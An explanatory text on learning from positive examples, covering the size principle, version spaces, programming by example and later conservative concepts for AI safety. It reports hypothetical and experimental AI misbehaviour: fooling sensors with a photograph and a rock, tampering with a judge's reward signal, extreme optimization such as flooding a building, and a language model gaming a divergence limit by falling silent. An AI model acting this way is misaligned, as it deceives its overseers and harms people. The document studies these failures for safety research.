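Positive examples raise the probability of smaller hypotheses relative to larger ones if the teacher draws the examples at random from the concept. Under a hypothesis that covers k equally likely instances, n examples then have a probability of (1/k)^n, as in Muggleton's score for learning from positive examples. Tenenbaum calls this preference for smaller hypotheses the *size principle* in *Bayesian Modeling of Human Concept Learning*.

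In the number game, "primes from 3 to 19" has 7 members and "odd numbers up to 100" has 50. If someone draws 3, 5, 13 and 19 at random, those draws are (50/7)⁴, or about 2,600, times as likely under the primes as under the odd numbers. The learner then multiplies this ratio by its prior odds. If it had considered "odd numbers" 1,000 times as plausible beforehand, the final odds would favor the primes by only 2.6 to 1.

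The size principle alone would always favour the bare list of examples. The prior probabilities prevent this. In the following illustration, the learner initially strongly prefers "odd numbers" and considers the bare list very unlikely.

| Rule | Members | Prior probability | Probability after four random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| odd numbers up to 100 | 50 | 90% | 0.4% |
| odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 5% | 23.8% |
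| primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | 4.9% | 63.6% |
| only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 0.1% | 12.2% |

The learner gives 7 an 88% chance of belonging to the concept, 9 a 24% chance and 21 a 0.4% chance. This is more informative than "undecided", but none of these probabilities reaches the 99.5% threshold, so a cautious learner would still have to ask about 7.

### How people generalize from random examples

Tenenbaum tested the size principle on six people, each of whom completed 216 trials. In each trial, dots appeared on a screen, and each dot showed one person's healthy levels of insulin and cholesterol. The participants knew that the dots were random examples from a rectangle of healthy levels, and had to guess the rectangle. Tenenbaum varied the number of dots from 2 to 50 and how far apart they were in each direction.

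People drew rectangles that extended beyond the dots, and extended further when the dots were more spread out or when there were fewer of them. The smallest rectangle around the dots, their least general generalization, doesn't extend beyond them. A model without the size principle extends the rectangle by the same distance however many dots there are. Only Tenenbaum's model reproduced both patterns, and it fitted the average results closely once it had a reasonable assumption about the typical size of a rectangle.

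The mathematics is simplest for a single attribute when the learner has no expectation about the size of the range. If n random examples span a distance r, the probability that the concept extends at least a distance d beyond them on a given side is

(r / (r + d))^(n − 1)

Suppose the user deletes emails that are 10 and 40 days old, so n is 2 and r is 30 days. The chance that the user also wants to delete 70-day-old emails is 50%. With five random examples spanning the same 30 days, the chance is already down to 50% for emails about 46 days old.

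An assistant that needs 99.5% confidence can extend its deletion rule less than four hours beyond the older of the two examples. When a wrong deletion is this harmful, weighing the hypotheses gives almost the same rule as the least general generalization. The participants in Tenenbaum's experiment only had to guess as accurately as they could, so their broader rectangles don't show that people would take the same risk with an action they couldn't undo.

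### When the examples aren't a random sample

The size principle fails if the choice of examples doesn't depend on the concept. In Yudkowsky's version of the number game, someone answers queries about a set of numbers. If the learner asks about 3, 5, 13 and 19, every rule that covers them guarantees four "yes" answers, so the factor of 2,600 disappears and the probabilities stay at their prior values in the table. The learner would give 9 a 95% chance of belonging, compared with 24% if the examples were random. An assistant must therefore record whether the user offered an example or answered a question about it.

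The principle also exaggerates the evidence when examples aren't independent. Suppose a user selects 20 newsletters and deletes them with one click, and "newsletters" covers half as many kinds of email as "bulk mail". If all kinds were equally common, 20 independent examples would favour the narrower rule by 2²⁰ to one, or more than a million to one. But the user made only one decision, and may have meant to delete the shops' emails next.

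This mistake makes the assistant too cautious when it is learning a rule about what to delete, but it is dangerous when the assistant is learning what to protect. If the user marks 20 emails from the bank as "never delete" with one click, the assistant could become almost certain that only the bank's emails need protection, and start deleting emails from colleagues.

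## Learning programs from a user's demonstrations

Deleting email takes only a yes-or-no rule, but many tasks need a program, such as numbering the lines of a long list or copying the middle three digits of a thousand phone numbers into a new column. In *programming by example*, the user does the first case or two by hand and the computer works out a program for the rest. Programming by example is the main practical test of how version spaces perform with only a handful of examples. Microsoft has offered a form of it in Excel since 2013.

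A user's demonstrations are as ambiguous as the examples in concept learning. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of methods for generating programs, calls ambiguity the main obstacle because many programs can fit the same examples but behave differently on new ones.

### Building a large version space from small ones

Mitchell's version spaces contain rules that answer yes or no. Lau, Domingos and Weld (2000), in *Version Space Algebra and Its Application to Programming by Demonstration*, extended them to functions with any kind of output. In a text editor, such a function takes the current text, cursor position, selection and clipboard, and returns what they should be after the next edit. There are too many of these functions to check one by one, so the designer builds the space from small parts with three operations:

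- A *union* pools two spaces. The rules for changing rows might include both "go to row 6" and "go down one row".
- A *join* pairs each rule in one space with each rule in another. A row rule and a column rule together give a cursor position, and a sequence of edits gives a program.
- A *transformation* adapts a space to a new kind of input or output. The arithmetic rule "add 1" can become "go down one row" or "go right one column".

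Joins make the storage compact. Suppose the user moves the cursor from row 5, column 1 to row 6, column 1. Two row rules fit ("row 6" and "the next row") and so do two column rules ("column 1" and "the same column"), giving four combined rules. A program with ten such moves has about a million (4¹⁰) consistent versions, but the computer stores only 40 row and column rules. This works if the rules are independent, so that any consistent row rule can go with any consistent column rule. Otherwise, the computer may have to store every combination.

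Mitchell's boundaries rely on the ordering from specific to general, which is of little use for a rule that moves a cursor to one place, but another ordering can replace it. Suppose a user moves the cursor to just before "Invoice 2031" and then to just before "Invoice 2078", and the computer assumes the user is searching for some string. The longest string that fits is "Invoice 20" and the shortest is "I", provided the cursor didn't pass another capital I on the way. The eight strings in between also fit, but the computer stores only the longest and the shortest. Searching for the longest string is the cautious choice because it stops at the fewest places, but it would miss "Invoice 2103".

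### One demonstration in SMARTedit

SMARTedit is a text editor built on this algebra. In Lau, Wolfman and colleagues (2001), in *Programming by demonstration using version space algebra*, the main example is a user who wants to delete every comment from the source of a web page. The user moves the cursor to the first comment and deletes it. SMARTedit ignores the individual keystrokes and compares the text and cursor before and after each action, so it doesn't matter if the user overshoots and comes back. Several rules fit the first move:

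- Go to row 4, column 21.
- Go forward 42 characters.
- Go to just after the next "sample", or just after the next "ample".
- Go to just before the next marker that opens a comment.

The word "sample" is there because it happened to precede the first comment. SMARTedit's first guess, with a probability of 36%, was to stop after the word "example" in the next paragraph. Its designers had made five-character search strings the most likely, which favoured "ample" over the four-character comment marker. The user pressed a button for another guess, and the second, with a probability of 26%, was right. That correction eliminated "sample", "ample" and the fixed row and column, and at the third comment SMARTedit gave the correct position a probability of 93%.

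A probability of 36% would be far too low to justify deleting email, but it does little harm here because the user watches each step before letting the program run by itself.

Lau and colleagues tested SMARTedit on 30 repetitive editing tasks. They counted how many demonstrations it needed before its preferred program handled all the remaining cases correctly.

| Demonstrations needed | Tasks |
|---|---|
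| 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 to 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 19 | 1 |

One of the researchers gave the demonstrations, so beginners might need to give more. Still, 18 of the 30 tasks needed at most two demonstrations, about as many as participants in a small user study were willing to give.

The task that needed 19 demonstrations involved reformatting an array of numbers. After two demonstrations, SMARTedit had a program that was correct through the eighteenth case. In the nineteenth, the array crossed a row boundary, where two programs that had agreed until then gave different results, and SMARTedit ranked the wrong one higher. If the user had demonstrated that case earlier, three demonstrations would have been enough. SMARTedit would also have avoided the error by acting only on unanimous predictions, since it would have stopped at the nineteenth case and asked the user.

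### FlashFill and the likeliest program

Excel's FlashFill feature grew out of *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011). The user types the desired output for a row or two, and the system fills in the rest of the column. The programs it learns can copy parts of the input, insert fixed text, repeat steps and treat different formats differently.

Suppose the desired output is 425-706-7709. There are 2¹¹ = 2,048 ways to cut these 12 characters into consecutive pieces, and many ways to produce each piece. But the string contains only 12 × 13 / 2 = 78 stretches of consecutive characters, so the system works out how to produce each stretch once and links them in a graph. Each path through the graph represents a set of consistent programs. When the user gives a second example, the system intersects the two graphs, much as Hirsh's method merges version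 spaces. The number of consistent programs can reach 10³⁰.

The system then picks the simplest program, not the narrowest. Gulwani counts a rule about a large class of characters as simpler than a rule about a smaller one, so "letters" ranks above "capital letters". This is meant to spare users with simple tasks from having to give extra examples just because the language can also express complicated tasks.

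Suppose the user has typed 706 next to the phone number 425-706-7709. The five programs below come from Gulwani's list of ways to extract 706. The last two columns show the results of running them on phone numbers in other common formats.

| Program | 425-706-7709 | 1-425-706-7709 | (425) 706-7709 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the second number | 706 | 425 | 706 |
| the second-to-last run of letters or digits | 706 | 706 | 706 |
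| everything between the first and last hyphens | 706 | 425-706 | nothing |
| the first number with a hyphen on each side | 706 | 425 | nothing |
| the first number after a number and a hyphen | 706 | 425 | 7709 |

Only the second program works for all three formats, but the single example does not favour it. A learner that filled a cell only when every program consistent with the example agreed would leave both new cells blank. It would fill almost nothing after one example, because "always write 706" is also consistent. A second example with different middle digits rules out that program.

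A program that gets every row right may still not do what the user meant. Ben Zorn, a colleague of Gulwani's, wanted to count visits to web pages in a "pictures" directory. The system had no term for "pictures", so its program counted visits to addresses with six slashes. This gave the right result for every row because only the picture pages had six slashes, but the program would also count a new page in a subfolder of another directory if its address had six. Like the rule about tanks and sunny days, the program relied on a coincidence in the examples, and Zorn had no reason to notice this in that spreadsheet.

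Gulwani tried the system on more than 100 tasks, mostly from Excel help forums and the Excel product team. It usually needed one round of examples if the user gave an example of each format at the start, and it never needed more than four. It can also detect some mistakes in the examples. One user typed "Kimberley, J." for Kimberly Jones, alongside correct entries for two other people. No program in the language could produce all three entries, but one could produce the two correct ones, so the system suggested "Kimberly, J." as a possible correction.

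### Asking about the inputs that matter

A *distinguishing input* is one on which consistent programs give different outputs, such as 1-425-706-7709 in the table. Gulwani's prototype runs the consistent programs on every row of the spreadsheet. Where their outputs differ, it enters the output of the top-ranked program and highlights the cell, and the user can pick a different output from a list. It doesn't narrow the programs down to one, because programs that agree on every row are equally good for that spreadsheet. Programs that agree on all the email an assistant has received so far are not equally good, because they can still differ on new messages.

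John Walkenbach, who writes books about Excel, doubted that people notice when the computer has learned the wrong program. He warned that FlashFill's output may contain exceptions "that you don't notice unless you examine the results very carefully". Mayer, Soares and colleagues quote this warning in *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* and test two remedies with people extracting data from text files. One lets users browse the alternative programs in plain English. The other shows users an input for which the programs give different outputs and asks which output they want.

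Both remedies significantly reduced errors without slowing people down. This suggests that people leave mistakes uncorrected when nothing draws attention to them, although the experiment counted errors in the finished work, not how often people noticed them. Participants slightly preferred being asked questions, which surprised the researchers because earlier users had wanted to see the programs. When Microsoft showed the program behind a similar tool, one expert implied that it was too hard to understand.

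Questions help only if people answer them correctly. In *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding et al., 2026), 18 computer science students were right 64.1% of the time when they had to supply the correct output for a given input, and 88.5% of the time when they could choose between descriptions of what the program should do.

The multiple-choice questions came from a system called Socrates. Suppose Alice blurs everyone's face but her own in a photo. Her edit might also fit "blur everyone who isn't smiling" and "blur everyone who isn't blonde". Socrates describes an imaginary photo in which Alice is blonde and smiling, a second person is smiling but not blonde, and a third is blonde but not smiling, then asks who should stay unblurred. Because the photo is imaginary, Socrates can ask about situations that don't occur in Alice's own photos.

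On 157 tasks, Socrates always found the intended program, while three earlier methods found it for 76% to 86% of the tasks they were tested on. When the earlier methods failed, it was mostly because they compared programs only on a fixed set of inputs, and the programs differed on other inputs. But these tests used a simulated user who never made a mistake, and the intended program was always among the candidates. A strict version space discards the right program after one wrong answer. If errors were independent, someone answering three questions would get all three right 69% of the time with multiple choice and 26% of the time when supplying outputs. Barnaby and colleagues' students could all program, so the average user might do worse.

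### Repair patterns from past code edits

Programmers often make the same kind of repair in many places, and anti-unification can turn a few such edits into a reusable pattern. Cerna and Kutsia list learning repairs from code repositories among the applications of anti-unification. Suppose two programmers each made one of the edits below, adding a check to code that could crash if an object was missing ("null").

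| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First edit | `user.isActive()` | `user != null && user.isActive()` |
| Second edit | `order.isPaid()` | `order != null && order.isPaid()` |
| Pattern | `x.m()` | `x != null && x.m()` |

The algorithm treats each edit as a single term with a "before" part and an "after" part, so the pair (user, order) becomes x in both. The pattern therefore checks the same object that the code then uses.

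A third edit might replace `file.name()` with `file == null ? "" : file.name()`, which supplies an empty name if the file is missing. The three "after" parts have different outermost symbols, so their least general generalization is a single new variable. The resulting pattern replaces `x.m()` with anything. It covers all three edits but can't repair anything, because the variable in its "after" part doesn't occur in its "before" part. A learner should therefore group similar edits before generalizing them. Revisar, which learns from Java projects, and Facebook's Getafix both do this.

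Narrow patterns are also safer. If both of the original edits were inside an "if" condition and the learner includes that context, the pattern applies only there. A broader pattern would match more code, including places where the programmer wants the program to stop if the object is missing. However, a narrow pattern fails to match some code that needs the same repair.

### Language models

A language model trained on a great deal of code can often infer which program a person probably means, without a specially designed language or hand-written ranking rules. But early work from 2024 found that language models weren't effective at programming by example unless researchers trained them further on similar tasks, according to *Programming by Examples Meets Historical Linguistics* (2025).

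*PBE Meets LLM* (Zhang and Park, 2025) compared GPT-4o with two older systems that search for a program in a restricted language. The task was to rearrange tables, with partial credit for each correct entry. GPT-4o scored 79.7%, Foofah 57.1% and Microsoft's Prose 47.3%. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, so its score is a poor guide to what language models can do now. GPT-4o also often wrote the wrong program when the examples were ambiguous. This weakness is harder to remove with a better model, because some of the missing information may exist only in the user's head.

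Zhang and Park also tried a hybrid that runs an older system first and uses the language model if that system does poorly. The hybrid scored higher than either method alone, but it doesn't check whether several programs fit the demonstrations. This gap is common. *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (2025) observes that most work on learning programs from examples assumes there are enough examples to determine a single program.

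Some newer systems do check. Socrates can take its candidate programs from a language model, then use logic to find where they differ. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, go further and use the model's own probabilities to weigh the candidates:

1. The language model writes many programs that might fit the user's examples.
2. The system discards those that don't fit and runs the rest on a random sample of inputs. Programs that give the same outputs on the whole sample form a group.
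3. It asks for the correct output on the input that it expects to tell it most about which group is right.
4. It repeats this until one group has more than half of the probability, asking the model for new programs if too few remain.

Chan and Cotterell tested this on 1,114 Python functions with six small open models. They compared it with letting the same model choose its own questions and decide when to stop. With ten starting examples, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model, rose from 29.9% to 41.5%. Olmo3-7B improved the most, by 22 percentage points, but Ministral-8B did worse with the new method. These results don't measure what the best models of late 2026 could do.

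The number of questions depends on how plausible the model found the right program at the start. If the right group begins with probability p and every answer provides at least one bit of information, an exact version of the method needs at most

⌊log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1

questions, where the brackets mean rounding down. For p = 1/1,000 that is nine. The method returns the wrong group exactly when some group that started with a higher probability also fits every answer.

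This happened often because the models were overconfident. The group a model initially considered most likely was right far less often than its probability implied. For the email user, the threshold would have to be 99.5% instead of 50%, and even that would be enough only if the model's probabilities were accurate.

Even programs in the right group may differ on inputs outside the sample, and Chan and Cotterell bound the resulting error rate. For a program that the model initially gave a probability of 1 in 1,000, the sample would need about 1,980 inputs to keep the error rate below 1 in 200 with 95% confidence. The user would label only the few inputs that the system asks about.

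Mitchell's guarantee doesn't hold for a version space sampled from a language model. It requires the set to contain every consistent hypothesis, or at least the right one, and a model may never write the program that the user has in mind. The sampled programs can then all give the same wrong output for an input, and because they agree, the system would not ask the user about it.

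## Conservative concepts for AI systems that act

An email assistant works on messages that other people have written, but a system that makes things chooses its own instances and may choose ones its teacher never imagined. In Yudkowsky's *burrito problem*, such a system has to use a few examples to make a new burrito that is real, not just a lookalike, and safe to eat.

### Making a sixth burrito

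Suppose the user shows the system five burritos and five other objects. A simple rule might accept anything burrito-shaped that consists mostly of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, which includes a burrito laced with botulinum toxin. The user could label such a burrito as a negative example, but the system might then use ricin, and a label for ricin wouldn't rule out radioactive iodine. Arbital proposes relying on the positive examples instead. None of the five burritos was poisonous, so a rule that covers them and little else should exclude poisons nobody listed.

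A least general generalization (LGG) can exclude poisoned burritos if the language is suitable. Suppose the system describes each burrito by the amounts of many chemicals in it. None of the five examples contains ricin, so the LGG, which is the smallest box around them, allows no ricin. The same goes for every other poison that the language can describe.

A conservative concept excludes harmless novelty in the same way. If acceptable burritos vary evenly along 50 independent attributes, the smallest box around five random examples covers, on average, about one in 640 million of them. Low coverage matters less to a system that makes burritos than to one that classifies them, because the first needs only one acceptable burrito, as long as it can make one precisely enough to fall inside the box.

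An AI system often can't make anything that fits the most specific concept consistent with its training data. Taylor et al. (2016), in a research agenda for AI safety, imagine a system that learns from detailed scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. A perfectly minimal concept would contain only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers. The system can't duplicate any of them to the precision of the scan, and may not even have paint in the right shades. The simplest concept may instead be too broad and include extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheaper to make.

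A conservative concept therefore has to be fairly simple too, whereas an LGG only has to be the narrowest description in its language, however long. Taylor et al. doubt that anyone yet knows what counts as a reasonable conservative concept, or whether such concepts have anything in common beyond matching people's intuitions. One possible definition they suggest is the set of unambiguously positive instances, which is close to unanimous classification.

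### Objects, not pictures of them

Two burritos can look identical in a photograph even if only one is poisonous. The narrowest description of the photographs would fit both, so the system needs a concept of the objects that caused the photographs. One robot that learned to put a block into a slot judged success from camera images, and it held the block where it appeared to be in the slot but was far away. Adding data on the position of the robot's joints fixed the problem.

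More sensors make deception harder but don't rule it out. Taylor et al. consider a system that should put a sandwich in a room, where a camera and a scale check the result. The system could fool them by putting a printed photograph in front of the camera and a rock on the scale. If it describes each situation by what it would observe after further actions, it can distinguish this setup from a real sandwich, because moving the camera would reveal the photograph. But if the system connects its sensors to a simulated room that responds just as a real one would, no later observation would reveal the deception.

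Taylor et al.'s tentative answer is for the system to look at the past as well. Just before it enters the simulation, it can still check the real room and find no sandwich. If its description of the world can change only gradually, the simulated room can't suddenly count as a room with a sandwich. They thought this was worth exploring, but nobody had formalised or tested it.

### Conservative planning

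A system might make a safe burrito by dangerous means. *Conservative planning* applies the same caution to the steps of a plan. The system favors plans that resemble either the usual way of doing things or plans the user has already approved. It would buy ingredients and cook them instead of building nanomachines to assemble a burrito. In a computer game where human players have shown it how to walk around, it would push a box along the ground even if it could fly.

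An unusual plan is sometimes better, perhaps because it has fewer side effects. The system could then flag the unusual step and ask the user to check it. This works only if the user can judge the step, which is doubtful when the step involves nanomachines.

Neither kind of conservatism supplies the right goal. Yudkowsky's example on Arbital is a system trained to produce smiles. With the simplest concept of a smile, it might turn everything within reach into microscopic smiley faces. A conservative concept would limit it to smiles on the faces of people who feel pleasure, and a conservative planner would use only familiar causes of smiles. Even with both, the system might give people heroin and breed more people to give it to. Yudkowsky claims only that this is closer to what the trainers wanted than the smiley faces are.

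### Taylor's measure of unnaturalness

In *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replaced the sharp boundary with a comparison of probabilities. The system first learns a *natural distribution* b, which gives the probability of each possible burrito when people make burritos in the usual way. Taylor assumes unlimited computing power for this step. The system then makes burritos from its own distribution f, which may differ from b because its factory can't make every burrito or because the user wants only good ones.

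The distribution f has u *bits of unnaturalness* if u is the smallest number for which every possible burrito x satisfies

f(x) ≤ 2^u × b(x)

If c(x) is the harm that burrito x does, and c(x) is never negative, then

expected harm under f = Σ f(x)c(x) ≤ 2^u × Σ b(x)c(x) = 2^u × expected harm under b

With 10 bits, the expected harm is at most 1,024 times that of natural burritos. If one natural burrito in ten million is poisonous, then at most about one in 9,800 of the system's burritos is poisonous, whatever the poison.

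It can also show when a factory is unsuitable. Suppose the system samples from b and discards whatever the factory can't make. If the factory can make one natural burrito in a thousand, f has about 10 bits of unnaturalness. If the factory can make only burritos that contain hostile nanomachines, the system is certain to produce one, because b gives every burrito at least a tiny probability. But u would be enormous, so the user could stop before making anything.

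Taylor points out that any new way of making burritos will produce some that were improbable under the old methods, so a strict limit on u could stop the system from acting even when the changes are harmless. Taylor also notes that the harm from natural burritos may be a poor baseline. A single burrito could conceivably change history for the worse, and the only reassurance is that it could equally well change it for the better. One bit of unnaturalness is enough to remove that reassurance, because f could exclude the half of all burritos with good long-term effects while at most doubling the probability of any burrito.

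Repeated sampling is a bigger problem. If the system makes ten independent burritos with 10 bits each, the batch has 100 bits, which allows a factor of about 10³⁰. This larger factor matters only when the harm depends on the combination of burritos. If each burrito does its damage separately, the total expected harm is still at most 1,024 times that of ten natural burritos. Taylor worries that a large number of burritos could reveal most of f, and that f could contain a dangerous message. A possible remedy is to also limit the unnaturalness of the process that chooses f.

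### The radioactive burrito

The measure also depends on which burritos the system was trained on. Armstrong (2017), in *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*, imagines that a distant gamma-ray burst has raised the level of radioactive carbon-14 throughout the food chain. Every training burrito contains the extra carbon-14, so the system learns that burritos are slightly radioactive. By the time it has to make one, the radiation has faded. No burrito it can make from ordinary ingredients matches b, so the measured unnaturalness is infinite.

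Now suppose some of the training burritos came in tin foil and bits of foil got into the food. The system learns that the amount of metal can vary. It could then fill a burrito with nanomachines that remove some of the ordinary carbon-12, which raises the proportion of carbon-14 to the expected level. The burrito would then score as more natural on Taylor's measure than it did without the nanomachines.

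Taylor replied that a burrito full of nanomachines would be very unnatural too, since natural burritos don't contain any. Armstrong agreed, but argued that the examples rule out every normal burrito and don't rule out the one with nanomachines. He added that he should perhaps have chosen a better example.

Both points can be right. If b gives no burrito a probability of exactly zero, as in Taylor's setup, what matters is which of two very improbable burritos is more probable under b. A fixed limit on u would probably reject both, and the system would make nothing. The danger comes when a frustrated user raises the limit or gives the factory more options until something passes, because the nanomachine burrito may pass first.

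Armstrong's example involves the same kind of accidental similarity that makes an LGG too narrow. An email assistant whose examples all come from one week will delete too little, but a system that can create the accidental feature itself may take drastic action to do so.

### Penalizing volume

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, proposed building conservatism into the training of a classifier. The classifier can answer "unknown" as well as naming a category, and training minimises

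total loss = errors on the examples + complexity + penalty on V

where V is the share of all possible inputs that the classifier assigns to a known category. An ordinary classifier that separates cats from dogs divides the entire space of images between the two, including images of neither. With the extra penalty, most of the space should become "unknown".

This fixes a fault in the formula for conservative concepts suggested by a reader of Yudkowsky's article, which counted only labelled examples as possible false positives. For the email assistant, the narrow rule accepts 4 of the 32 kinds of email and the broad rule accepts 16. If each condition in a rule adds 0.1 to its score and the penalty equals V, the narrow rule scores 0.3 + 0.125 = 0.425 and the broad one 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. Neither rule makes errors on the examples, so the learner chooses the narrow one, which has the lower score.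 More positive examples outside its boundary would increase its error term and eventually lead the learner to choose a broader rule.

For a decision tree over discrete attributes, a program can calculate V exactly by adding up the inputs that reach each branch. For a neural network that classifies images, it can't try every image, and random images are nearly all noise, so sampling them would hardly ever produce a cat. Turner suggests working in a compressed representation of the images and searching for the outer surface of each accepted region. Finding the surface is nearly enough, because almost all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies near its surface. In 100 dimensions, the outermost 5% of the radius contains 99.4% of the volume. The search time still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and Turner didn't report an experiment.

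Volume is also an imperfect proxy for danger. Almost no possible arrangement of atoms resembles a burrito, so a classifier that accepts all burritos, poisoned or not, already has a V close to zero. Turner expected the raw share to be negligible in the total loss and wanted a function that magnifies it. Even then, excluding poisoned burritos might reduce V less than excluding some large, harmless variation. Lee and colleagues' Pessimistic-ERM avoids part of this problem by counting accepted instances in a reference sample instead of measuring the whole space.

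### Would a good judge be enough?

Paul Christiano (2016), an AI alignment researcher, questioned whether conservative concepts need special work. In a comment on Yudkowsky's article, he distinguished two situations. In the first, the designers hope that the system will extend the concept "burrito" to new cases as they intended, which Christiano felt hopeless about. In the second, they have a judge, a process they can run to decide whether an object is a burrito, and they only need the system to avoid mistakes.

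Christiano argued that ordinary training should make a system conservative if the system earns a reward whenever a judge approves. If "definitely a burrito" is an easy concept to learn, the system can earn high rewards by making only definite burritos, so nobody has to design a conservative concept for it.

Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed a judge that nobody could tamper with. A capable system might take control of the reward signal, or use a poison unknown to the people who built the judge. He also thought generalizing cautiously from sample burritos sounded much simpler than defining a judge that could recognise every poison.

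Christiano replied that the crucial question is how powerful the judge has to be. If it only has to be modestly more capable than the maker, the overhead is manageable. A judge that checks a random 1% of burritos can use 50 times the maker's resources on each one and still use only half as many in total as the maker. The judge could also evaluate the steps of a plan before the system takes them, and examine the computation that produced the plan. Christiano still didn't think simply asking the judge would be enough, and said the biggest open problem for his approach was finding a strategy that lets the judge win.

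Random checks suit mistakes that a system can make and learn from. If the judge checks one burrito in 100, a poisoned one has a 99% chance of being served. To prevent irreversible harm, the system has to be cautious before its first mistake, or the judge has to check every risky step.

### Choosing the most extreme member

A system that has learned a narrow concept by one of these methods still has to decide which member to make. Suppose the examples include a 200-gram burrito cooked for 8 minutes and a 400-gram burrito cooked for 20. The smallest box around them accepts any weight from 200 to 400 grams with any cooking time from 8 to 20 minutes. If the user wants as much food as possible per minute of cooking, the system will choose 400 grams and 8 minutes, which may leave the middle raw.

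The box should not include this combination, because the range of safe cooking times depends on the weight. If every member of the concept were safe, it wouldn't matter which one an optimizer chose. Mitchell's guarantee for version spaces therefore still applies under optimization when its assumptions hold, because it covers even the most extreme instance that every hypothesis accepts. A guarantee about error rates doesn't carry over in the same way, because it applies to instances drawn from a particular source, and an optimizer selects instances differently.

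A small error rate can therefore be misleading. Suppose one in a million accepted burritos is dangerous, and whatever makes it dangerous also improves its score. A system that picks an accepted burrito at random has a one-in-a-million chance of harm, but one that generates a million and picks the best has a 63% chance, because that is the chance that at least one of the million is dangerous.

Choosing the best of n samples from b makes any burrito at most n times as likely as it is under b. By Taylor's measure, choosing from 1,024 samples therefore adds at most 10 bits of unnaturalness, and choosing from a million adds at most 20.

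Extreme choices are to be expected when a goal mentions only some of the things people care about. The computer scientist Stuart Russell observed that an optimizer will often set the variables it is free to choose to extreme values. The system that maximises the number of smiles makes each one as small as possible, because size was left free. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* describes how obvious patches fail, using a system that has to fill a cauldron with water:

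- If more water scores higher, the system floods the building.
- If it may move no more than 50 kilograms, it builds other machines that move the rest.
- If four buckets earn full marks, it keeps refilling the cauldron to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%.
- If any plan with a 99.9% chance is good enough, flooding the building is still among the acceptable plans, and some other part of the system may prefer it.

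Asking for the most typical instance doesn't help either. According to a comment under Taylor's post, the most probable arrangements of atoms under almost any distribution would be small, cold, crystalline burritos, which have very little of the random detail found in a typical burrito.

Yudkowsky accepted that a powerful optimizer might find a dangerous instance inside even a conservative concept. He again suggested flagging unusual steps for the user. He also suggested defining "conservative" to exclude any instance that is the only one with whatever property the optimizer was seeking. But then any planned event might count as exceptional just because the system planned it.

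Taylor's later idea, the *quantilizer*, limits the optimization itself. A quantilizer ranks possible actions by how likely they are to succeed, then picks at random from the top 1%, say, with each action weighted by its probability under a natural distribution. No action becomes more than 100 times as likely as under that distribution, an increase of about 6.6 bits. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, gives the example of a system whose goal is to win money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer could still cause one, but at most 100 times as often as actions drawn directly from the natural distribution would.

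Taylor et al. consider choosing that distribution the main problem. A random action from it has to be safe, and a random action from its top 1% has to be good enough to do the job.

### When the natural distribution is itself a guess

A system usually has to learn b from examples, and staying close to a learned b doesn't guarantee staying close to the people it imitates. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove this in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* for a related measure, the *KL divergence*, which averages the logarithm of f/b instead of taking its maximum. Suppose a cook never adds poison, but the model learned from the cook's examples doesn't rule it out and gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000. A system that adds poison at that rate matches the model exactly, but its divergence from the cook is infinite.

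An optimizer can seek out such leftover possibilities. Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher, rewarding it for positive sentiment in the student's replies and limiting how far it could depart from the original model over the whole conversation. The teacher learned to say almost nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the reward program scored as neutral. When another language model compared transcripts, it preferred the original teacher to the one trained under the looser of two limits 88.7% of the time.

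Even under the tighter limit of 10 nats, or about 14.4 bits, many of the teacher's replies were empty. A single departure of that size corresponds to an event with a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubted that as many as 1 in 22,000 of the original training conversations contained a teacher who kept silent like this. Their explanation is that a predictor does not readily rule out simple behaviour. The teacher's switch to silence counted against the limit, but staying silent afterwards added almost nothing.

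### A pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make caution part of the quantity that the system optimizes. Their agent keeps a list of *world-models*, programs that predict what the agent will observe and how much reward it will receive, with a probability for each. At every step it does the following:

1. It takes the most probable world-models until together they have more than a chosen share β of the probability.
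2. It rates each plan by the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts.
3. It finds the plan with the highest rating.
4. It either follows that plan or lets a trusted mentor act.

The agent defers to the mentor when its best plan has a rating of zero. Otherwise it picks one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It defers if this estimate exceeds its own plan's rating by more than a random margin.

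In this example, the agent can cook burritos by the usual recipe or add a new preservative.

| World-model | Probability | Reward for the usual recipe | Reward with the preservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| the preservative is harmless | 70% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| the preservative is poisonous | 27% | 0.6 | 0 |
| the water supply is contaminated | 3% | 0 | 0 |
| average | | 0.58 | 0.63 |

An agent that maximises the average uses the preservative. With β = 95%, the pessimistic agent considers the first two models. It rates the usual recipe 0.6 and the preservative 0, so it cooks as usual. With β = 99%, it considers all three models and rates both plans 0, so it leaves the cooking to the mentor.

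As in a version space, a plan has to be acceptable under every remaining hypothesis. But here the agent gives a low rating from the start to a plan that looks excellent under one hypothesis and disastrous under another, rather than first accepting a set of plans and then looking for the most extreme one.

The main safety theorem concerns an event E that has never happened, such as the system poisoning someone. Consider a model that agrees with the real world in every way until E happens, after which it predicts zero reward forever. As long as E hasn't happened, this grim model predicts everything as well as the true one, so no evidence can count against it relative to the truth. If β is high enough, the grim model stays under consideration and gives any plan that would immediately cause E a rating of zero. If the grim model starts with probability p, the chance that the agent never causes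 E for the first time by its own action is at least

1 − (1 − β)/p

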